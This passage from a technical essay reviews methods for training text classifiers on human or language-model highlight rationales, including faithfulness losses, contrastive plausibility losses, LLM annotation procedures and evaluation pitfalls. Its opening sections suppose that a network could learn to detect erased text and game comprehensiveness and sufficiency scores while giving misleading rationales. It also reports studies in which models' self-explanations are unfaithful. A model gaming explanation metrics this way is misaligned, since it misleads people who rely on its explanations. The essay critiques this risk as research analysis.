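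Nobody has claimed that UNIREX or REFER contains such a wrapper, but both train the predictor on the same three kinds of input and reward it for the same outputs. A large network could learn to stay confident on "lacks cohesion" alone, lose confidence on "A horror movie that", and keep using "horror" whenever the review is intact. Its faithfulness losses would then be low even though its rationale was misleading.

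UNIREX's results give some reason for concern. With random rationales, the faithfulness loss raised comprehensiveness on SST to 0.171, above the 0.119 of three-step integrated gradients on an ordinary classifier. Because the rationales were random, the gain must have come from the predictor becoming more sensitive to missing words. Chan and colleagues also applied their SST-trained system to other tasks, including hate speech detection, where its label F1 was about 10% but its comprehensiveness score still exceeded its sufficiency score. They take this as evidence that faithfulness carries over to new tasks, but a learned reaction to erased text would also carry over.

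The Goodhart paper objects that comprehensiveness and sufficiency can rise to near-perfect levels without any improvement in the explanations. It concedes that optimising a measure is not cheating, and notes that the effort to raise accuracy produced better image classifiers even though accuracy doesn't capture everything people want from them.

A second reply is to train the predictor on randomly erased text, as Hase and colleagues propose, so that such inputs resemble its training data. The Goodhart paper objects that the retrained model is not the one people wanted to explain, and that nobody has made a positive case for the scores even with this flaw fixed. The first objection does not apply to UNIREX, because its retrained predictor is the one in use. But a predictor trained on erased text can still treat it differently from intact text.

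Chan and colleagues can also reply that their framework does not require these two scores, so a developer could train on one measure of faithfulness and test on another. Their ablation on SST includes a small test of this, using the version with a shared encoder.

| Faithfulness loss used in training | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness only | 0.350 | 0.310 |
| Sufficiency only | 0.166 | 0.152 |
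| Both | 0.302 | 0.113 |

Training on comprehensiveness gave the best comprehensiveness score but a worse sufficiency score than the 0.255 of the selector trained on highlights alone. Training on sufficiency left comprehensiveness close to that selector's 0.142. These comparisons are rough because that selector has a separate encoder. Chan and colleagues take the results as a sign that the two losses complement each other. The results also show that improving the score used in training barely improved the other, whereas one would have hoped for both to improve if the predictor had come to rely on the selected words.

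A better test would replace words instead of removing them. If "A horror movie that lacks cohesion" becomes "A silent movie that lacks cohesion", a predictor that relies on the displayed phrase, "lacks cohesion", should keep its output, and one that relies on the genre should change it. This test leaves no gaps for a wrapper of this kind to detect and exploit. Until systems trained on faithfulness losses pass such tests, their scores can't establish that joint training removes the trade-off.

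### Tracing the cost in accuracy

Resck and colleagues use no selector. They train an ordinary classifier that reads the full text, then explain its predictions with a general-purpose method such as LIME. They use human highlights only in an additional loss on the classifier, and they leave the explanation method out of that loss to avoid teaching the model to manipulate the method.

The loss compares the human highlight with random selections of words from the same text. Let $g(\cdot)$ be the classifier's raw score for the correct label, $\dot{x}$ the human highlight, and $\tilde{x}_1, \dots, \tilde{x}_m$ a set containing the highlight and $m-1$ random selections. For one text, the loss is

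$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrast}} = -\ln \frac{e^{g(\dot{x})}}{\sum_{j=1}^{m} e^{g(\tilde{x}_j)}}$$

Suppose the classifier gives "negative" a score of 2 for "lacks cohesion", 3 for the random selection "horror movie" and 0 for "A that". The loss is 1.35, and it drops to 0.41 if the score for "horror movie" falls to 1. The classifier therefore has to treat the human evidence as stronger than other parts of the review, and an accurate explanation method should reflect that change.

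Resck and colleagues combine this with the ordinary label loss, using weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ that add up to one:

$$\mathcal{L} = w_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} + w_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{contrast}}$$

They expect accuracy to fall as $w_2$ rises, because the classifier trains more on highlights and random fragments and less on text like that in the test set. They use an optimisation algorithm to pick a range of weight pairs, train a classifier for each, and keep the Pareto-optimal classifiers. A classifier is Pareto-optimal if no other is at least as good on both measures and better on one. If one classifier has an accuracy of 92% and an agreement score of 0.40, and another has 91% and 0.60, both qualify. A third with 90% and 0.55 does not, because the second beats it on both. The resulting curve shows how much accuracy is lost for each gain in plausibility, and the developer decides how much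 to give up.

They tested this on hate speech, tweets and film reviews, using two small versions of BERT and a logistic regression model. They report significantly more plausible explanations, with performance drops that were never substantial and sometimes negligible. The improvement was largest for texts whose explanations had been wrong. Two training losses can therefore conflict in principle but reduce performance very little in practice, at least on tasks where the words people mark carry most of the information.

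The curve plots accuracy against agreement, so a classifier can do well on both and still have misleading explanations. Resck and colleagues assume a perfectly faithful explanation method in their derivation, but acknowledge that none is known. They therefore measure comprehensiveness and sufficiency separately, and report that their approach preserves faithfulness. But their classifiers train on isolated highlights, so part of any gain in sufficiency may come from training on short, fragmentary text.

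## Using highlights written by language models

A developer who can't afford human highlights can use a language model to write highlights instead. The prompt contains a text and an instruction to copy out the words that support its label. A program then finds those words in the text and marks them with ones and the rest with zeros. The result has the same form as a human highlight, so it can replace or supplement human highlights in any of the training losses described so far. Yeo and colleagues got similar marks from an entailment model, but they first had to tune it on human highlights. A general-purpose language model needs only instructions and perhaps a few examples.

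### Evidence for a label or an explanation of a model

Prompted highlighting differs from self-explanation, in which a language model classifies a text and then marks the words behind its own decision. A self-explanation can be faithful or unfaithful to the model that wrote it. But when the marks are used to train a selector, the predictor is usually a different, smaller model. If GPT-4 highlights "lacks cohesion" and a BERT predictor classifies by "horror", the highlight is an inaccurate description of BERT's decision, just as the same highlight from a person would be.

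It is doubtful how well a model's highlights reflect even its own reasons for a prediction. In *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024) masked the words a model had highlighted and counted how often its predicted label changed. They first fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on e-SNLI, because untuned models often gave nearly everything the same label. Masking the model's own highlights changed 22% of its predictions, compared with 28% for random words, 46% for words picked by a gradient method and 51% for human highlights. Mistral 7B's highlights also did worse than random words, though Llama 2's did slightly better. Models sometimes highlighted too few words or words that weren't in the text, which explains part of the poor result.

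Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They masked a tenth of the text in film-review sentences and news articles. Starting with the words the model had marked lowered its confidence at least as much as starting with human highlights. They masked the most damaging marked words first, and the effect was weaker in random order. They also tested only texts that the model had classified correctly.

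### The annotation procedure in two papers

Mihaila (2026), in *Learning to Explain*, and Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *LIME-LLM*, describe the same procedure for producing the marks they needed for SST-2 and for CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled as grammatically acceptable or unacceptable.

1. **Calibration.** They asked GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to label posts from HateXplain and mark the supporting words. They compared the marks with the human highlights in that dataset and chose Claude 3.5 Sonnet.
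2. **Prompt design.** They highlighted 30 sentences by hand for each of the two tasks, refined the instructions with these examples, and kept the best of seven prompts. The prompts asked for a label, the words that justify it and a brief explanation.
3. **Annotation.** They ran the chosen prompts on the training sentences and discarded every sentence for which Claude's label differed from the true one. After light spot checks, they had marks for 5,971 training sentences from SST-2 and 2,426 from CoLA.

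The table gives F1 against human highlights.

| Model | SST-2 | CoLA |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.60 | 0.37 |

These scores seem to come from the hand-highlighted seed sentences, since neither paper describes any other human highlights for the two tasks outside the test sets. With only 30 sentences, the difference between the two Claude models on SST-2 is not meaningful, and choosing the best of seven prompts on so few examples inflates the chosen prompt's score. Neither paper reports the calibration scores on HateXplain, or any score for GPT-4o, although those scores were used to choose the model that did the annotation.

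The precision and recall figures also show how much Claude marked, since

$$\frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}} = \frac{\text{words marked by the model}}{\text{words marked by people}}$$

On SST-2, recall was 0.77 and precision 0.58, so Claude marked about a third more words than people did. On CoLA, recall was 0.92 and precision 0.85, so it marked only 8% more.

### What a network learned from the marks

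Mihaila used the marks to train ExpNet, a small network that estimates which words a person would highlight. Its inputs are attention weights from the last layer of a frozen BERT classifier. For each word, each of the twelve attention heads supplies two numbers, which measure how much BERT's classification token attends to the word and how much the word attends to that token. ExpNet converts these 24 numbers into a probability through one hidden layer of 16 units. Its loss is a variant of cross-entropy that gives less weight to words the network already gets right. BERT reads the whole text, so there is no hard mask.

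Mihaila trained ExpNet on two tasks at a time and tested it on the third. In the table, "best other method" is the highest score among twelve standard ways of explaining a classifier, such as LIME and gradient methods. The last column gives the estimated score for marking the whole text.

| Test task | Source of the training marks | Random | Best other method | ExpNet | Whole text (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
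| HateXplain | Claude only | 0.387 | 0.396 | 0.473 | 0.56 |
| SST-2 | Claude and people | 0.258 | 0.350 | 0.398 | 0.41 |
| CoLA | Claude and people | 0.293 | 0.356 | 0.468 | 0.36 |

Mihaila must have swapped the random scores for HateXplain and CoLA by mistake. On CoLA, several methods found every highlighted word with a precision of about 0.22, so people highlighted no more than 22% of the text. Marking every word would then give an F1 of only about 0.36, and a random choice can't do better.

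HateXplain is the cleanest test because ExpNet was trained without human highlights and tested only on human ones. It beat random marking and the twelve other methods, so some of what it learned from Claude's highlights on film reviews and ungrammatical sentences helped it predict human highlights on hate speech. But marking the whole post would probably have scored higher than ExpNet.

Length also explains much of ExpNet's lead. Mihaila limited the other methods to nine words per post on HateXplain, and by the formula above they marked only about half to two-thirds as many words as people did. ExpNet had no limit and marked almost exactly as many as people did. Several of the other methods had higher precision, up to 0.54 compared with ExpNet's 0.47. On CoLA the limit was 15 words, so most of the other methods marked nearly the whole sentence.

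Mihaila prefers to measure explanation quality by agreement with people rather than by erasure scores, partly because erased text is unfamiliar to the classifier. That is a fair objection, but agreement doesn't measure faithfulness either. ExpNet may have learned which attention patterns accompany words that people would mark, whether or not BERT's prediction depends on those words.

*LIME-LLM* uses the highlights only to tune the instructions for a method that explains existing classifiers. The method hides some of a text's words and asks a language model to fill the gaps with fluent alternatives, some chosen to keep the label and some to change it. It then fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs on 20 such versions. Replacing words instead of deleting them should make the method a better guide to what the classifier uses. But Mihaila and colleagues measured its agreement with human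 highlights on 50 texts per task and called the result fidelity. An accurate explanation would score badly on this measure if the classifier relied on a word that people didn't highlight, such as "horror".

### How closely the marks match human highlights

Fayyaz and colleagues tested language models on 300 examples each from e-SNLI and FEVER, two of the ERASER datasets. They gave the models the true label and asked for the words that supported it, first with no limit on how many and then with the same number as in the human highlight. The table gives F1 as a percentage.

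| Model | e-SNLI, free length | e-SNLI, human length | FEVER, free length | FEVER, human length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 51.4 | 52.5 | 29.5 | 43.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 43.1 | 46.1 | 22.8 | 34.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 37.7 | 43.1 | 23.8 | 28.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 38.6 | 45.7 | 14.7 | 20.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 36.4 | 40.1 | 24.7 | 26.2 |
| Random words | – | 26.5 | – | 33.9 |

All five models clearly beat random words on e-SNLI, but only GPT-4 Turbo did on FEVER. FEVER's highlights are continuous passages that include words such as "on", while the models tended to return separate names and nouns, so a better prompt might help a good deal. Even so, selectors trained on human highlights scored far above GPT-4 Turbo in DeYoung and colleagues' experiments, with a token F1 of about 70 on e-SNLI and 81 on FEVER. Those selectors had thousands of examples to learn each dataset's conventions from,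 including e-SNLI's ban on highlighting premise words in neutral pairs.

On HateXplain, GPT-3.5's highlights appear to match people's as well as people's match each other. Nirmal, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpretable Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Model-extracted Rationales*, asked GPT-3.5 to pick out hateful passages, derogatory terms and swear words. After removing stop words, they found that 60% of the words marked by either GPT-3.5 or people were marked by both. Muhumuza and colleagues' figures for pairs of HateXplain annotators were 57% to 59%, although they examined only posts with disputed labels.

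Jarolím, Fajčík and Makaiová (2025), in *Can LLMs extract human-like fine-grained evidence for evidence-based fact-checking?*, collected two sets of human highlights for 186 Czech and Slovak claims. The two sets agreed at an F1 of 48, while the language models Qwen3 14B and DeepSeek-R1 32B reached 56 and 55 against one of them. These scores don't show that the models are better than people. Every model agreed more with the highlights made in one annotation program than with those made in the other, so the software probably caused some of the human disagreement. Jarolím and colleagues also had to exclude invalid answers, including any that didn't copy the text exactly. Mixtral had the most, at 61.8% of its answers. They warn that the excluded texts may be the harder ones.

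Models' highlights agree less with people's as the task gets harder. For film-review sentences in English, Brandl and Eberle mostly found kappas between 0.4 and 0.6 for four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. For signs of forced labour in news articles, kappa ranged from 0.12 to 0.48, with the highest values for signs that have obvious keywords, such as excessive overtime. For claims about climate change, kappa was 0.24 at best, compared with 0.36 between people. On the news articles, people marked more words that tell a victim's story, while the models marked more facts and figures.

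Studies of related marking tasks suggest that larger models have come closer to human annotators but do not yet match them. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) tested models on marking translation errors, propaganda techniques and faults in generated text. The models agreed only moderately with skilled annotators, but their error rate was similar to that of skilled crowd workers. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports that people marking translation errors agreed with each other significantly better than with any of four language models on every measure.

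*From Triage to Impact* (2026) tested newer models, including Grok 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on Persian hate speech. It reports that a model's similarity to the best-matching human passage was consistently higher than its average similarity to all the passages, and takes this as a sign that models can find individual pieces of evidence. But a maximum can never be lower than an average, so the direction of the difference is not evidence of this ability. *MFTCXplain* also scores a model against the human highlight that fits best, which makes agreement look higher than comparing the model with a typical annotator would.

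### Hard cases, shared errors and length

Mihaila's filter discards a sentence when Claude's label is wrong, because highlights that support a wrong label would be bad training targets. This removes more hard cases than easy ones. Suppose 900 of 1,000 film reviews are clear and 100 are mixed, and the model labels 98% of the clear ones and 60% of the mixed ones correctly. The filter keeps 882 clear reviews and 60 mixed ones, so the share of mixed reviews falls from 10% to about 6%. Since the filter checks only the label, some of those 60 will be reviews where the model guessed the label correctly but highlighted poorly.

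How much this matters depends on the task. The models in Brandl and Eberle's study scored 98% or more on English film-review sentences, so a filter would discard very little. GPT-3.5 labelled only 58% to 66% of posts correctly in four of Nirmal and colleagues' five hate-speech datasets, and filtering there would remove more than a third of the posts. *HARE* (2023), which trains hate-speech classifiers on written explanations, keeps the items that the language model labels wrongly, with their true label but no explanation. A selector could use the same rule, but it would still get few highlights for hard texts.

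The developer could instead give the language model the true label, which many human annotators also receive. No text is then lost, but the model may find words to justify a label it would not have chosen. Marks that depend on the label can also reveal it. Nirmal and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to answer "non-hateful" if it found nothing to mark, so an empty list shows that GPT-3.5 judged the post non-hateful. Their classifier receives the extracted words together with the full post, and its accuracy was within a point of the text-only version on four datasets and eight points higher on the fifth. They call the system faithfully interpretable, following FRESH, but FRESH's predictor reads only the extract, while their classifier also reads the post and can therefore ignore the extract.

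A second objection is that one language model repeats the same mistakes across thousands of texts. If annotators each miss a random 20% of the evidence, a selector learns a probability of about 0.8 for every kind of evidence and keeps all of it with a cut-off of 0.5. If instead sarcasm makes up 20% of the evidence and the language model always misses it, the total number of errors is the same, but a selector that can recognise sarcasm learns to drop it every time, even with more training data.

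Using several models helps only if they make different mistakes. In a Hindi post in *X-MuTeST* (2026), people marked three expressions as hateful, but GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 both found only the explicit insult, "dogs", and missed the verb "bark" and an idiom for being stung by something. This is a single example, but models trained on similar text would probably miss the same kinds of expressions.

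The prompt also determines how much a model marks. In Fayyaz and colleagues' experiment, telling GPT-4 Turbo how long the human highlights were raised its FEVER score by almost 14 points. That length isn't known for texts nobody has highlighted, although a developer could estimate an average from a small highlighted sample. The length of human highlights also depends on the instructions, and Chiang and Lee's more than doubled it on SST-2. If a prompt produces overlong marks, a developer can change it and run the model again, which is much cheaper than hiring annotators a second time.

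### Cost and consistency

The main argument for using language models is cost, since Kasner and colleagues report that the models mark text for a fraction of what people charge. At the 110 seconds per sentence that Joshi and colleagues measured, one person would need about 180 hours to highlight Mihaila's 5,971 training sentences by hand. API charges still limited Mihaila to roughly 6,000 sentences from SST-2, which has many more.

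Language models' highlights may be most reliable on tasks that need few human highlights. They match people's highlights fairly well on film-review sentences, but Chan and colleagues' selector needed only a few dozen human highlights to achieve most of its gain on such sentences. Highlights for thousands of texts would be more useful on harder tasks like MultiRC. The low agreement between models and people on climate claims and long articles suggests that models' highlights are less reliable on such tasks, at least for the small models that Brandl and Eberle tested.

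Another advantage is consistency, since one model with one prompt applies roughly the same standard to every text, while crowd workers differ in effort and in how much they mark. Nirmal and colleagues show a HateXplain post in which people marked words with little relevance, such as "prominently", and GPT-3.5 did not. They suggest that models' highlights could therefore be less noisy training targets. Less noisy targets would be easier to learn, but a model can also apply the wrong standard consistently, as in the sarcasm example.

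### When models also write the test

If a language model writes both the training and the test highlights, the evaluation becomes circular. A selector that copied Claude's SST-2 highlights perfectly would score 1.0 against more of Claude's highlights but only about 0.66 against human highlights, judging by the precision and recall on the seed sentences. In the first score, every error shared by the training and test highlights would count as correct.

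It is unclear how much this affects the two papers. The main text of *Learning to Explain* describes the SST-2 and CoLA test sets as independently annotated by two people, but its appendix says that two people independently verified marks generated by a language model on 195 SST-2 sentences and 51 CoLA sentences. The appendix of *LIME-LLM* says the same. Someone who checks existing marks may accept a reasonable choice that she wouldn't have made herself. Two people who check the same marks will also tend to agree, which could have contributed to the high Krippendorff's alpha of 0.84 on SST-2. The HateXplain test avoids this problem because its highlights come from the original annotators.

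Having people check a model's highlights is still a sensible way to improve training data. Nirmal and colleagues propose that experts check highlights a model has produced at scale. To find out whether checking also works for test data, a developer could have one group highlight texts from scratch and another correct a model's highlights on the same texts, then compare the results.

Public datasets can cause a less visible kind of circularity. Brandl and Eberle point out that SST is probably in the language models' training data, and that the human highlights may be too. A model that has memorised highlights would agree with people more on those texts than on new ones.

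### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have published a direct comparison between a selector trained on human highlights and the same selector trained on a language model's highlights of the same texts. ExpNet's HateXplain test comes closest, but it includes no version trained on human highlights and does not measure faithfulness. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) could supply the human-highlight half of the comparison for attention weights. It trains them on the words that at least half of the annotators marked, then measures plausibility and faithfulness.

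For a hard mask, MultiRC would be a good choice, because label-only training does poorly there and human highlights help a lot. A developer would train four versions of one select-then-predict system, each several times:

1. with human highlights;
2. with a language model's marks on the same texts;
3. with marks on the same texts, limited to the length of the human highlights;
4. with marks on as many texts as the cost of the human highlights would pay for.

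The prompt should show the language model the question but not the candidate answer, so that its highlights can't reveal whether the answer is true, just as MultiRC's human highlights can't.

The test highlights should be exhaustive and come from people who have not seen any model's highlights, preferably on texts too new to be in the language model's training data. Besides measuring agreement and label accuracy, the developer would replace every kept word with a filler word to see how much the mask alone reveals about the label. She would also change individual words in the full text to check whether words outside the rationale affect the predicted label by changing which words the selector keeps.

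If the third version did much better than the second, the main problem with the highlights would be their length, which a better prompt could fix. If the fourth version beat the first, language models would be the better use of the money despite their errors. If the versions agreed equally well with people but their masks revealed different amounts, agreement alone would be a poor basis for choosing between human and model highlights.
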